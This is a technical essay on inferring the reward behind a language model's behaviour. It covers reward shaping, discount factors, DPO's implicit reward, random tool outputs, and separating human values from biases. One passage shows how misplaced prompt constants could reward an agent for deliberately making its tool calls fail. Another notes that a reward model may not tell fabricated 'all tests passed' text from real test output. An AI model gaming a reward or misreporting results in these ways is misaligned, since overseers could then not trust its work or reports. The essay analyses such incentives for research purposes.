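Every correct response earns a higher combined reward than every wrong one, so an optimal policy always answers correctly when a correct response exists. This guarantee applies only to optimal policies. Suppose training can reach either a model that is right 90% of the time with clear reasoning or one that is right 95% of the time with muddled reasoning. The first earns a combined reward of 0.88 and the second 0.82, so the less accurate model scores higher.

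With a penalty for straying from the reference, the difference also shows in behaviour. The checker alone would leave the two correct responses in their original proportions, while the combined reward, at β = 0.1, would multiply the odds of the clear response over the muddled one by about 3.3.

The thinking score can have a large effect on training even when α is small. Zhang, Li and colleagues train with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several responses to a prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides by the standard deviation. When all the responses are correct, the checker scores them equally, so their rewards differ only through the thinking score, and the division cancels α. If the clear and muddled responses in the example formed a group of two, they would get +1 and −1 whether α was 0.2 or 0.002.

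The thinking reward can still be useful. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it raised the average on maths benchmarks to 46.0%, from 44.0% with the checker alone. The designers wanted a preference for clear reasoning, and they could get it only by changing the objective. Anyone inferring the training reward behind such a model should therefore expect it to include that preference.

### Same optimum, different model

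Even when a design passes the check, the trained model may differ from one trained without shaping, because real training is noisy and stops short of the optimum. With γ = 1, the shaped rewards from text s to the end of the response add up to R(x, y) − Φ(s). Suppose a half-finished solution has a 70% chance of success and Φ(s) = 0.7. The shaped rewards for the remaining tokens then add up to 0.3 if the solution succeeds and −0.7 if it fails, instead of 1 and 0. The average direction of the update is the same, as Li, Vu and colleagues proved for shaping by the value function, but a good potential removes much of the noise.

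Many algorithms also give more weight to rewards that arrive soon after a token. Shaping immediately credits a token for improving the expected outcome, whereas a single reward at the end reaches that token only through the algorithm's own value estimates. A poor potential loses this benefit. Müller and Kudenko accept less accurate labels from small, cheap models because errors in the potential affect the speed of learning but not the optimum.

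Chan and colleagues compared giving the reward as a lump sum with dividing the same total among a response's tokens. When they trained GPT-2 to write positive film reviews, dividing the reward by attention matched the best lump-sum result in fewer than half the steps. With reviews of 140 to 160 tokens, lump-sum training often collapsed, while even an equal division of the reward remained stable. In a separate test with a 7-billion-parameter assistant, an automated judge preferred the attention-trained model's answers to the lump-sum model's 69% of the time. The finished models were clearly different even though the two objectives had the same optimum.

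These differences can also affect what an observer infers. Nikulkov trained Llama 3.1 8B with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that subtracts an estimate of a text's value from the reward that follows. With the settings he used, this is the same calculation as R(x, y) − Φ(s). PPO usually learns the estimate during training. When he instead used a frozen reward model trained to predict final scores, the resulting model scored similarly on a separate reward model but diverged 26% less from its starting point. For a given β, the average implicit reward of a model's own responses is β times this divergence, so an observer would find an average 26% smaller and might wrongly conclude that the training reward had been weaker.

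## Extra data and assumptions that narrow the ambiguity

A model's behaviour shows how attractive each next token is, but not how much of this comes from the token's own reward rather than the value of what follows. Separating the two requires a different kind of evidence or an assumption about the reward. Several ways of doing this work well in grids and random environments, but some of them do not help with text.

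### A second discount factor

Changing the discount changes how much weight an agent gives to later value relative to immediate reward. In the earlier example of two rooms, an agent with rewards of 0, −9, 1 and 10 behaved exactly like an indifferent agent at γ = 0.9. At a discount of 0, both agents would consider only the next reward. The indifferent agent would still choose each option equally often, but with β = 1 the other agent would leave room 2 about 8,100 times as often as it stayed.

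In their Theorem 2, Cao and colleagues consider an observer who sees two soft-optimal agents with the same reward but different discounts, different dynamics or both. A change to the reward leaves both agents' behaviour unchanged only if it is potential shaping under each agent's discount and dynamics, possibly with a different potential for each. If every such change requires at least one of the two potentials to be constant, the two agents together identify the reward up to a constant.

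They tested this in an environment with ten states, five actions and random transitions. Fitting a reward from six different starting points to one policy at γ = 0.95 reproduced the policy almost perfectly each time, but the fitted rewards were wrong. When they added the policy for γ = 0.25, the fit recovered the true reward up to a constant, apart from small numerical errors.

*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives an equivalent condition that is easier to check. It uses a matrix with a row for each state-action pair and two columns for each state, one for each agent's potential. The reward is identified up to a constant exactly when the matrix's rank is one less than its number of columns. In 100 random environments with 18 states, and therefore 36 columns, the rank was 35 every time.

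For text, we can work out the condition by hand. Let Φ₁ be the potential of an undetected change at discount γ₁, and Φ₂ its potential at γ₂. Both describe the same change to the reward, so for every token that leads from text s to text s',

γ₁Φ₁(s') − Φ₁(s) = γ₂Φ₂(s') − Φ₂(s).

Write u(s) for γ₁Φ₁(s) − γ₂Φ₂(s). The equation then becomes

u(s') = Φ₁(s) − Φ₂(s).

The right-hand side doesn't depend on which token the model adds, so u must be equal for all texts that are one token longer than s (siblings). Any u that satisfies this rule gives a valid pair of potentials, because we can solve the two equations for Φ₁(s) and Φ₂(s). For complete responses, u is zero because both potentials are zero. A second discount therefore leaves one free number for the prompt and one for each set of unfinished siblings, instead of one for each unfinished text.

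In the two-token example, the unfinished texts are the prompt, a and b. Because a and b are siblings, there are two free numbers instead of three. We can add one constant to the rewards of both first tokens and another to the rewards of all second tokens. This changes nothing because every response has one token in each position.

The table shows how often the model would start with *a* under each of the three rewards from that example. The second-token probabilities are the same under all three.

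| Reward | γ = 1 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit reward | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Moved to the end | 80% | 67% | 50% |
| Third reward (−3 for a, 4 for b) | 80% | 5.7% | 0.1% |

Suppose a second model, trained at γ = 0.5, starts with the token *a* two-thirds of the time. Let D be the difference in immediate reward between the two opening tokens and W the difference in the value that follows. The first model's log-odds give D + W = 1.386, and the second's give D + 0.5W = 0.693. So W is 1.386 and D is zero, and the two opening tokens have the same immediate reward.

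### Longer responses and early stopping

With three-token responses, there are seven unfinished texts, which form four groups: the prompt; a and b; aa and ab; and ba and bb. A second discount therefore reduces the free numbers from seven to four. Three are constants, one for each token position, and the fourth is a trade-off between the branches that start with a and with b.

For discounts of 1 and 0.5, one example of this trade-off changes rewards only in responses that start with a. It subtracts 1 from the reward for the first token, adds 3 to the reward for the second and subtracts 2 from the reward for the third, whatever the second and third tokens are. The return changes by −1 + 3 − 2 = 0 at γ = 1 and by −1 + 1.5 − 0.5 = 0 at γ = 0.5, so the change cannot be detected from either model.

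A third discount would reveal it. At γ = 0, for example, later tokens don't count, so nothing offsets the 1 subtracted from the opening token. For responses of n tokens, n different discounts are enough to determine the reward up to one constant per position. This is because the change to a response's return is a polynomial of degree at most n − 1 in the discount, and its values at n discounts determine all its coefficients.

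Rolland and colleagues prove that observing behaviour at two discounts is enough to predict it at any third if the environment has an action that commutes with every other, so that taking the two in either order gives the same result. Actions that append different tokens don't commute, because ab and ba are different texts, and the trade-off shows that the prediction can then fail.

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a second discount removes all but about one in 100,000 of the free numbers. This helps compare alternative tokens, but it doesn't determine the rewards along any single response. In a response of 300 tokens, each unfinished text belongs to a different set of siblings, leaving 300 free numbers for 300 token rewards.

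So far, we have assumed that all responses have the same length. If the model can stop after any text, including the prompt itself, the ambiguity almost disappears. Stopping produces a complete response, for which u is zero, so u must be zero for all its siblings too. Only u at the prompt remains free, which gives the prompt constant. If the model must write at least one token, one more constant remains, which moves reward between the first token and the second.

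Real language models can usually stop at any point, so two discounts would in principle identify every token's reward up to the prompt constant. But the observer would need the probability of stopping mid-sentence, which is tiny and hard to estimate. Errors also grow when the two discounts are close together. In the two-token example, W is the difference between the two log-odds divided by the difference between the discounts. At discounts of 1 and 0.99, an error of 0.01 in one of the log-odds would shift W by 1. The observer also needs two models that started from the same reference, learnt from the same reward with a known β, and came close to soft-optimality.

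### A second environment

Changing the dynamics can provide the same kind of information. Amin and Singh consider an experimenter who chooses the environments, such as a psychologist who builds several mazes for one mouse. They assume a strictly optimal agent whose reward depends only on the state. If the experimenter can choose any transitions between a fixed set of states, the experiments identify the reward up to scale and shift (unless the agent is indifferent to everything), and the number needed grows only logarithmically. If only certain environments are available, choosing the most informative one at each step is nearly the best strategy.

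An experimenter who works with text has fewer options, since they can't change what text results from adding a token. They can forbid some tokens, but with γ = 1 this reveals nothing new about a soft-optimal model. The probability of each response is proportional to its reference probability times exp(R/β), so removing some responses leaves the proportions of the others unchanged. In the two-token example, if we forbid ab, then aa, ba and bb still occur in the ratio 6 to 1 to 1.

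Changing the length limit is more informative. If each response ends after one token, the model chooses that token for its immediate reward alone, as it would at a discount of 0. In the two-token example, this model and the original one together leave only the two position constants undetermined. For longer responses, a separate model for every length up to the maximum would leave one constant per position undetermined. This works only if training still gives the tokens in a shortened response the rewards they would have earned in the full one. If a grader instead scores the shortened text as a complete answer, the models have different rewards and we can't combine their evidence in this way.

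Rolland and colleagues prove that some ambiguity remains, however many environments we use, whenever the state includes an exogenous variable. Such a variable's next value depends only on its current value, so the agent's actions can't affect it, and a reward that depends only on it doesn't affect behaviour. The prompt is exogenous because it stays the same while the model writes, which is why no remedy based on behaviour removes the prompt constant. When all responses have the same length, the token's position is exogenous too, which explains the position constants.

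An observer may not need to identify the reward fully, though. Rolland and colleagues show that an observer can predict optimal behaviour in a new environment from those already observed exactly when watching an agent in the new one would not narrow the class of possible rewards further. They tested this in a grid with exogenous wind direction. After four agents, each with a different distribution of wind directions, observing more agents added no information. The inferred reward was still wrong, but it produced the right policy for a new distribution of wind directions.

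### Rewards that depend only on the state

Another approach is to assume that the reward has a restricted form. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) aims to learn a reward that still works after the dynamics change. A shaped reward may stop working, because the reward for each action includes the potential of the state that action used to lead to, even if it now leads somewhere else.

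One approach is to learn a reward that depends only on the current state, together with a separate shaping term that absorbs the value function. If the true reward also depends only on the state and the dynamics satisfy a further condition, the learnt reward gives the right policy under any dynamics. Conversely, a reward that works under all dynamics must depend only on the state.

Cao and colleagues found the original statement of the condition on the dynamics imprecise and restated it. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them, or if a chain of such links connects them. With deterministic transitions, behaviour identifies a state-only reward up to a constant exactly when all states are linked to each other.

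Shaping adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward. For the new reward to depend only on s, this amount must be the same for every action in s, so all the states that can follow s must have the same potential. If these constraints link all the states, the potential is constant everywhere. In the two-room example, room 1 can lead to either room when staying is allowed, so the rooms are linked and the method works, but it fails if the only option is to switch rooms.

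The linking condition also fails for text. Each text after the prompt has only one predecessor, so texts are linked only if they are siblings. In the two-token example, there are four unlinked groups (the prompt, a and b, aa and ab, ba and bb), and the potential can differ between them. Kang notes that deterministic systems with little branching routinely fail the condition. Text can branch 100,000 ways at every step but still fails, because its branches never rejoin. Rolland and colleagues point out that the same condition decides whether two discounts identify a reward in a fixed environment, which is why siblings also appeared in that derivation.

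Requiring the reward to depend only on the text reached doesn't restrict it. The new text includes the last token and everything before it, so any reward for choosing a token is also a reward for reaching a text. For example, a reward of −3 for starting with "a" is the same as a reward of −3 for reaching the text "a".

Assuming that the reward doesn't change over time is equally unhelpful for text generation. If an agent visits the same room early and late, this assumption applies the same reward function to both visits. But a given text after a given prompt always has the same length, so a reward that varies with the token's position is already a fixed function of the text.

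### Restrictions that different texts share

A restriction on the reward can narrow the ambiguity if it forces different texts to have the same reward. Suppose the outcome reward depends only on how often each token occurs. Then ab and ba must have the same reward, and with a uniform reference, a soft-optimal model would write them equally often. The model in the example writes ab 20% of the time and ba 10%, so the data rule out this restriction.

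A different restriction fits, in which the reward is p for starting with a, q for following it with another a, and zero otherwise. After a, the odds of another a are 3 to 1, so q = log 3, or 1.10. The value after a is therefore log 2, or 0.69, while the value after b is zero. The odds of starting with a are 4 to 1, so p = log 4 − log 2 = 0.69. Under this restriction, a and b should also be equally likely after b, and they are.

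Within this family, the data fully determine both numbers. Suppose instead that the model earns rewards only for complete responses, with p' for ab, q' for aa and nothing for the other two. The data then give p' = 0.69 and q' = 1.79, and this restriction makes the same correct prediction. Yet starting with a earns 0.69 in the first family and nothing in the second. Behaviour can rule out a restriction that gives the wrong outcome rewards, but it can't distinguish between restrictions that allow the same outcome rewards.

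Rolland and colleagues study restrictions of this kind in general, with rewards that are weighted sums of known features. Their model of a firm's investment decisions has 400 states and an exogenous productivity shock. Without restrictions, observing two environments did not identify the reward, because the rank was 552 and identification required 799. When they assumed the reward was a weighted sum of output, existing capital and new investment, the data identified all three weights exactly. Not even an additive constant was left undetermined, because no combination of the three features is constant.

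For the same reason, restricting the features can remove the prompt constant from a language model's reward. If no feature is shared by all responses to a prompt, the reward can't contain such a constant. Comparisons between prompts then depend entirely on this assumption, which same-prompt data can't check.

### Conventions that look like findings

Econometricians obtain a unique reward by declaring that a certain action earns zero. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) extends this to any rule that fixes an average reward in each state. The rule specifies weights μ(a | s) for the actions and a number g(s), and requires

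Σ_a μ(a | s) r(s, a) = g(s).

Putting all the weight on one action gives the traditional anchor. With equal weights and g = 0, the rewards in each state sum to zero. Each rule selects exactly one reward from the class, and the paper gives a method for computing it.

The table shows the two-token example at γ = 1 under several conventions. All the rewards produce the same model, but they differ in how much more the model receives for starting with a than with b.

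| Convention | Reward for starting with a, minus reward for starting with b |
|---|---|
| Token b always earns zero | 0.69 |
| The two tokens' rewards average zero after every text | 1.24 |
| Every text has value zero (the implicit reward) | 1.39 |
| Token a always earns zero | 1.79 |

The first row gives the same reward as the restriction with p and q because the data show no difference between the tokens after b. The restriction assumed there was no difference, and the data could have contradicted that assumption. The convention allows a difference and only selects a representative of the class, so no behaviour could contradict it.

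Like the econometricians' anchor, the choice of representative doesn't affect comparisons between policies in the original environment, but it does affect how the reward itself is interpreted. For example, starting with *a* earned 1.24 more than starting with *b*, but that number depends on the convention.

A rule of this form can also express real evidence. In the paper's medical example, records of patients' outcomes under standard care can supply the average reward g(s). For a language model, a training record might show that every token before the last earned zero. The two opening tokens would then earn the same reward, which would rule out all four rows in the table and leave only the prompt constant undetermined. Knowing the true reward of one response to the prompt would fix that constant. The threshold questions described earlier for preference data supply similar information, provided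 that people's standards are the same across prompts.

### Keeping the whole class

If no further evidence is available, we can keep all the rewards that fit and choose an answer that does reasonably well under each of them. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* defines a loss for each answer under each reward, then selects the answer whose largest loss over the rewards that fit is smallest. The selected answer's largest loss measures how uninformative the data are for the question. This measure is more detailed than the earlier test of whether the data suffice, which gives only a yes or no.

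In the paper's example, Alice drives along a three-lane road and has unknown preferences about passing balls, squares and triangles. The goal is to estimate how much she prefers always steering right to always steering left. The data consist of one demonstration, two comparisons between policies and three comparisons between trajectories. Among the rewards that fit the data, the answer ranges from −0.62 to 1.02. The midpoint, 0.2, has the smallest worst-case error, 0.82. An estimate based on an arbitrary reward from the set could be wrong by as much as 1.64. The true answer is 0.39, but the range includes zero, so the data don't establish which policy Alice prefers.

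For text, the largest possible error depends on which quantity we estimate. In the two-token example, every reward in the class gives aa a return 1.79 higher than bb, so the largest possible error in that difference is zero. But the difference between the reward for starting with a and the reward for starting with b could be any number, so the error in any estimate of it has no upper limit.

Bounds on the reward make the second question manageable. The paper assumes each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, but that range is too narrow here, because the rewards of the two tokens that can follow "a" differ by 1.10. If every token's reward lies between −1 and 1, the difference between the opening tokens' rewards must lie between −0.21 and 2.

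Suppose we need a policy for one-token answers, where only this difference matters. Always choosing a loses at most 0.21 compared with the best choice, while always choosing b could lose 2. Choosing a 91% of the time reduces the largest possible loss to 0.19. An observer who happened to pick a reward from the class with a difference of −0.2 would always choose b and could lose almost 2.

The guarantee depends on the bounds, which come from outside the data. If token rewards can range from −2 to 2, the difference can be anywhere from −2.21 to 4. The safest policy then chooses *a* only 64% of the time, and its largest possible loss rises to 1.42.

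## Tool calls, user turns and other random transitions

A language model that works as an agent writes only part of its transcript. Program outputs and user replies add text that the model did not choose, so the same action in the same state can lead to different next states. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) points out that the usual formula for the implicit reward then no longer holds, because it assumes deterministic dynamics.

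Some tools are deterministic. Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, trained models to solve maths problems by writing code, and the code written so far normally determines what the interpreter prints. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) classes most practical training with automatic checkers as deterministic too. *DRIFT* (2026) removes chance by always giving a wrong answer a fixed reply, such as "Incorrect, please try again". In these cases each action still leads to only one next state, so the earlier results hold.

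When a transcript outgrows the model's context window, software may drop the oldest part. After this truncation, two different histories can leave the model with the same text. *RTPO* (2026), a method for training agents, deliberately merges histories that differ only in the model's internal reasoning. It assumes that the reward for a turn depends only on what the agent visibly does.

Merging is harmless to the argument for DPO if the remaining text contains everything that matters for later rewards and transitions. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) notes that methods like DPO also apply in deterministic environments such as robotics, where the state need not contain the history. But if the reward depends on text that the model can no longer see, its behaviour can be misleading about the reward. Suppose a response of two tokens earns 1 if they match and 0 if they differ, with a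 uniform reference and β = 1. A model that can see the first token when it picks the second produces a match 73% of the time. If the first token disappears before then, the model's best policy is to choose both at random, and an observer would conclude that the reward doesn't depend on matching.

### The leftover term

For a soft-optimal agent with γ = 1, the implicit reward of an action is

β log(π(a | s)/π_ref(a | s)) = r(s, a) + E[V(s')] − V(s).

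When transitions are random, the expected value E[V(s')] generally differs from the value of the state that the agent actually reaches, so the values along a complete trajectory no longer cancel exactly. Adding up the steps gives

sum of implicit rewards = G(τ) − V(s₀) + sum of (E[V(s')] − V(s')).

The last sum, the leftover term, is the luck term from Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's identity with its sign reversed, so it is negative after good luck and positive after bad luck. Xiong and colleagues derive the same equation for agents that use tools, and show that with probability at least 0.9 the leftover is no larger than four times the square root of the summed variances of the next-state values. Randomness that doesn't affect the next state's value, such as the wording of a greeting, therefore adds nothing.

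DPO assumes that two trajectories' implicit rewards differ by the same amount as their returns. The starting value cancels if both trajectories begin with the same prompt, but the terms left over from random transitions generally differ.

This is easy to miss because the chance of a particular tool output is the same for the trained model and the reference model, so it cancels in the ratio of their trajectory probabilities. But that ratio is not proportional to exp(G/β) when tool outputs are random. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) derives its version of DPO by normalising over whole trajectories, as if the agent chose the tool's outputs along with its own tokens, which is valid only when those outputs are deterministic.

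### A tool that works half the time

Suppose a model can answer from memory, for a reward of 0, or call a tool that succeeds half the time. The episode ends after either action. Under one reward function, a successful call gets 2 and a failed call gets 0. Under another, both get 1. The expected reward of a call is 1 under both functions, so with a uniform reference and β = 1, the model calls the tool 73% of the time in either case.

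Labellers who compare finished runs by their return can tell the two rewards apart.

| Comparison | Success 2, failure 0 | Success 1, failure 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Successful call preferred to failed call | 88% | 50% |
| Successful call preferred to memory | 88% | 73% |
| Failed call preferred to memory | 50% | 73% |

The two rewards differ by what Skalse and colleagues call redistribution over next states. Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories can reveal this difference, but a policy cannot, because behaviour shows only the average value of a gamble, as in Kim and colleagues' counterexample with uniformly random transitions. If the tool improves to a success rate of 90%, a call is worth 1.8 under the first reward and 1 under the second, so the model should call the tool 86% of the time under the first and still 73% under the second.

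DPO mispredicts these comparisons because the model writes the same tokens before a success as before a failure. The two outcomes therefore have equal implicit rewards, and DPO predicts that labellers will prefer the success 50% of the time, when they actually prefer it 88% of the time. If successes and failures appear equally often in comparisons with answers from memory, tool calls win 69% of those comparisons, and the fitted model calls the tool 69% of the time instead of 73%.

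The error can also reverse the ranking. Suppose a tool call has a reward of 10 when it succeeds, which happens 30% of the time, and −2 when it fails. Its expected reward is 1.6, so a soft-optimal model would use the tool 83% of the time. But calls win only 38% of comparisons with answering from memory, so DPO would teach the model to avoid the tool. The comparisons understate the benefit of the rare large gain because a success with a reward of 10 wins hardly more often than one with a reward of 3.

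### How multi-turn preference methods respond

Xiong and colleagues restrict their method to tools whose output is determined by the history. They sum the log-ratios of the model's messages and leave out the tool's text. The loss printed in the paper swaps the preferred and rejected trajectories. Using only checks of the final answer, they raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model from 77.5% to 83.9% on school maths and from 46.1% to 51.2% on harder competition problems.

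For random replies, they say that the same loss is biased and suggest estimating the leftover term with a value network, then using it as a margin in each comparison. In the example with rewards of 2 and 0, this would subtract 1 from the log-odds of a successful call over memory and add 1 to those of a failed call. Both would then equal 1, the correct difference in expected reward. They leave this method to future work. It is less simple than DPO because the developer must also learn a value function.

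A tool's output can be repeatable and still be uncertain to the model. A search engine may return the same page every time, but a model seeing the question for the first time doesn't know how useful that page will be. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* treats some random tool responses as deterministic functions of random noise. This helps its proofs but would not solve the problem for DPO, because the model has to act without seeing the noise. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that DPO on full trajectories could teach web-browsing agents to explore optimally, but their derivation supports this only if the model can anticipate the value of each page it opens.

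Another solution is to compare single actions in the same state. *Agentic-DPO* (Chen and Yuille, 2026) starts from an expert's trajectory. At each step it samples four actions from the model being trained, discards any equivalent to the expert's, and uses the most probable of the rest as the rejected action. It never executes the rejected action, so that action's random outcome cannot affect the comparison. This fits the theory, because a soft-optimal agent chooses between actions according to their Q-values, which already average over the possible outcomes.

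This raised a 9-billion-parameter model's success rate on a retail customer service benchmark from 21.7% after imitation to 41.4%, compared with 40.0% for online reinforcement learning with GRPO. But the resulting log-ratios are poor evidence about the size of reward gaps. Every pair favours the expert's action, so there are no choice frequencies from which to estimate how much better it is. The method also divides β by the square root of the longer action's length in tokens, so no single β converts the log-ratios into rewards.

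Other methods do not solve the problem. *DiaTool-DPO* (2025) compares dialogues that start with the same request and list of tools, which cancels the starting value, but later user replies and tool responses can still differ by chance. *SDPO* (2025), a method for social dialogue, compares segments whose lengths it can control, because a normalising term fails to cancel when conversations differ in length. Its derivation assumes that the best policy can weight how often it reaches each pair of history and reply by the exponential of the pair's reward. If reporting a tool's success earned a reward of 2 and reporting its failure earned 0, successes would have to occur about 7.4 times as often as failures, which no policy can achieve with a tool that works half the time.

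Reinforcement learning on observed rewards avoids this bias because it averages over many runs, but luck makes the average noisy. *Turn-PPO* (2025) identifies uncontrollable environment responses as a source of this noise and addresses it by estimating values for whole turns instead of single tokens.

### When labellers ignore luck

The DPO errors above arise because labellers judge finished runs by return. Labellers who judge by regret rate only the decisions, so they rate a failed call no worse than a successful one. Apart from the penalty, the sum of implicit rewards also measures only the decisions, since it adds up each action's Q-value minus the value of the state. Labels based on regret therefore suit DPO even when transitions are random, but they no longer distinguish rewards of 2 and 0 from rewards of 1 and 1.

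*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* tested whether the wording of a question controls which standard people use to answer it. In a grid world with tunnels that led to random places, ten people per condition compared stretches of a vehicle's route. Asking which path reflected "better decision-making" moved answers towards regret, but not significantly. Asking which path people would "prefer to start with" was meant to make them count where the vehicle ended up, but it significantly moved their answers towards regret. Based on this small sample, a developer can't assume that wording a question to elicit one standard will make people use it.

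### Taking a reward to a new environment

Skalse and colleagues' Theorem 4.2 concerns a reward learnt under one set of transition probabilities and used under another. It applies when the reward may depend on the next state and the evidence is a Q-function or something computed from one, such as a policy. For any choice of expected rewards in the new environment for the state-action pairs whose transitions differ from the old one, some reward produces those values and still fits all the old evidence.

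The proof needs only two linear equations for each action. Say the tool's success rate rises from 50% to 90%, and call the rewards for success and failure x and y. The old evidence requires an average of 1, and we choose −10 as the new average:

0.5x + 0.5y = 1 and 0.9x + 0.1y = −10.

The solution is x = −12.75 and y = 14.75. A solution always exists because two different probability distributions can't be multiples of each other. Smaller changes in the success rate require more extreme rewards. If the rate rose only to 51%, an average of −10 would require rewards of −549 and 551. Bounds on the reward therefore help when the change is small. If both rewards lie between 0 and 2, moving from 50% to 51% changes the average by at most 0.02.

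Rewards of this kind occur in practice. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) lets the reward for an agent's message depend on the environment's response, so the user's next reply can determine that reward.

The dynamics change substantially when a reward learnt on single answers is applied to an agent that uses tools. With single answers, a token that calls a tool is just appended to the text, but for an agent, the tool's output follows. That step from call to output never occurs in single answers, so the evidence from them doesn't constrain its reward. Even if the reward is bounded, any value within the bounds fits that evidence.

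If the reward depends only on state and action, a Q-function identifies it completely and the theorem no longer applies. The freedom that a policy leaves can still cause errors when the dynamics change. Suppose the model writes a one-token report after the tool responds, earning 2 after a success and 0 after a failure. If the success rate rises to 90%, the true gap between calling the tool and using memory is 1.8. The gap in the implicit reward is still 1, because it includes the report's expected value at the old success rate. The error of 0.8 is exactly the change in the expected value of the next state. Comparisons of finished runs avoid this error because they reveal the separate rewards for success and failure.

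These guarantees cover only states that the training data reached. Skalse and colleagues warn that if the reachable states are very different from those, the learnt reward depends mostly on how the learning algorithm extrapolates. In a single answer, the model may have made up the words "all tests passed", whereas in an agent's transcript they may be real test output. A reward model trained on data without genuine tool outputs has little basis for treating the two differently.

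If a developer puts real tool outputs in the prompt and asks labellers to compare possible next messages, each history is a separate prompt with its own prompt constant. These constants are harmless for single answers, because the model cannot choose its prompt, but an agent influences which history comes next, so the constants reward it for reaching some histories instead of others. Suppose a reward model gives 5 to a good apology after a failed call and 3 to a good report after a successful one. The comparisons would fit equally well if every message after a failed call scored 5 less, yet an agent trained on the original scores would gain by making its calls fail. To put the two histories on one scale, labellers need to compare whole runs that start from the same request.

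## From the inferred reward to the intended objective

Even if an observer recovers the outcome reward behind a dataset or a model exactly, apart from the prompt constants, the scores may differ from what people wanted. For example, they may match people's wishes only on the responses that developers tested. A model trained on the scores also may not have the objective of raising them.

### Values and mistakes

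A preference label records a judgement, which depends on what the labeller believes and notices as well as what they want. Suppose labellers prefer a confident answer to a hedged one 73% of the time, so the inferred reward gap is 1. They may value confidence at 1, or they may not care about it but mistake it for accuracy, which adds 1 to their judgement. They could even dislike confidence by 1 and be misled by 2. If w is the value they place on confidence and b is the bias, the labels show only that w + b = 1, so even the sign of w is unknown.

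Collecting more labels doesn't help. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about a language-model judge that favours long responses. Without unbiased human labels to compare it with, more judged examples only give a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) states the problem in general terms. It describes a person by a reward R and a planner p, a function that turns any reward into a policy and so contains all the person's skill, ignorance and bias. The observer sees only the policy π = p(R). Any reward can then explain any policy, because one possible planner outputs π for every reward.

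Every class of equivalent rewards in the earlier sections depended on a fixed planner, such as strict or soft optimality. If the planner isn't fixed, the class contains every reward. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result by Everitt and colleagues that, in that case, whatever policy a helper follows, there is some reward under which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible.

### Why simplicity is not enough

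Scientists often face many theories that fit the data and choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann ask whether this would work here, measuring the complexity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest program that outputs both. They name three pairs that fit any deterministic policy π:

- a planner that always outputs π, with a reward of zero everywhere
- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else
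- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the previous reward multiplied by −1

In any reasonable programming language, the complexity of all three pairs is at most a small constant above that of the simplest pair that fits. This is because a program for the simplest pair can also produce π by applying the planner to the reward, and a few more instructions turn π into any of the three.

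The implicit reward is a soft counterpart of the reward in the second pair, since it rewards a model for writing what it already tends to write.

If a sensible explanation of a person's behaviour is that they pursue R with planner p, the same behaviour also fits someone who wants −R and whose planner reverses the sign of the reward before applying p. The two descriptions differ in length by only a few instructions, so simplicity hardly distinguishes a person's values from their exact opposite.

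Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation people would find reasonable is much more complex than the three pairs. Their evidence is that human biases are intricate and that people disagree about them. For example, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for goods, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable planner would have to include such details.

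The conjecture is the weakest part of the argument. Human behaviour is very complex, so a reasonable explanation may also be very complex and still be the shortest way to generate it. The three pairs are built from the policy, so they would then be slightly longer than the reasonable explanation. But changing the programming language can alter the lengths by more than this difference, so the conclusion of an observer who relied on length alone would depend on an arbitrary choice of language.

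A broader objection is that the argument would also rule out physics. One could "explain" the history of the universe by an empty starting state and a law that lists every event, but physicists prefer simple theories and succeed with them. The comparison is fair for predicting behaviour, because all the pairs predict the same policy and nobody needs to choose between them. The choice matters when someone wants to change one part of a pair and keep the other. For example, an assistant that is supposed to serve people's values while correcting their mistakes has to distinguish the values from the mistakes.

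### Assumptions that separate the two

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions about what counts as a value or a mistake, because behaviour alone can't supply them. In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong (2020) considers how many are needed. In his optimistic scenario, a few labelled examples are enough, such as a statement that a certain case of anchoring (the effect of irrelevant numbers) is a bias. Once an algorithm has learned to distinguish values from mistakes, it can learn the rest from psychology papers and fiction. Before then, it could treat a psychology paper only as more human behaviour.

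In the pessimistic scenario, values and biases are too entangled for a few examples to separate. Armstrong thinks anchoring is formally very close to a taste preference. An algorithm might therefore match people's judgements on every labelled case but still classify new ones badly. Language models have already learnt from the literature he mentions, which should help with biases that people have named and agree on. It helps less where people disagree about whether something is a bias.

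Sammy Martin suggests in a comment on the essay that researchers compare what people do with what they approve of. For instance, people seem to discount the future more heavily in their actions than in their stated preferences. If a value affects both actions and approval equally and a bias affects only one, the difference between actions and approval points to the bias, but someone still has to decide which of them to trust.

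Another approach is to study people's mistakes on tasks where their goal is known. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. An observer who knows that people underestimate how long work takes can tell whether the student wanted to finish earlier or later, but an observer who assumes only random errors can't.

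Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate how simulated agents with various biases planned their moves around a grid. They trained one version first on tasks with known rewards, and started another from the assumption that the agents were close to optimal. Learning the biases helped somewhat, but this gain was smaller than the loss from replacing an exact planning algorithm with a less accurate network.

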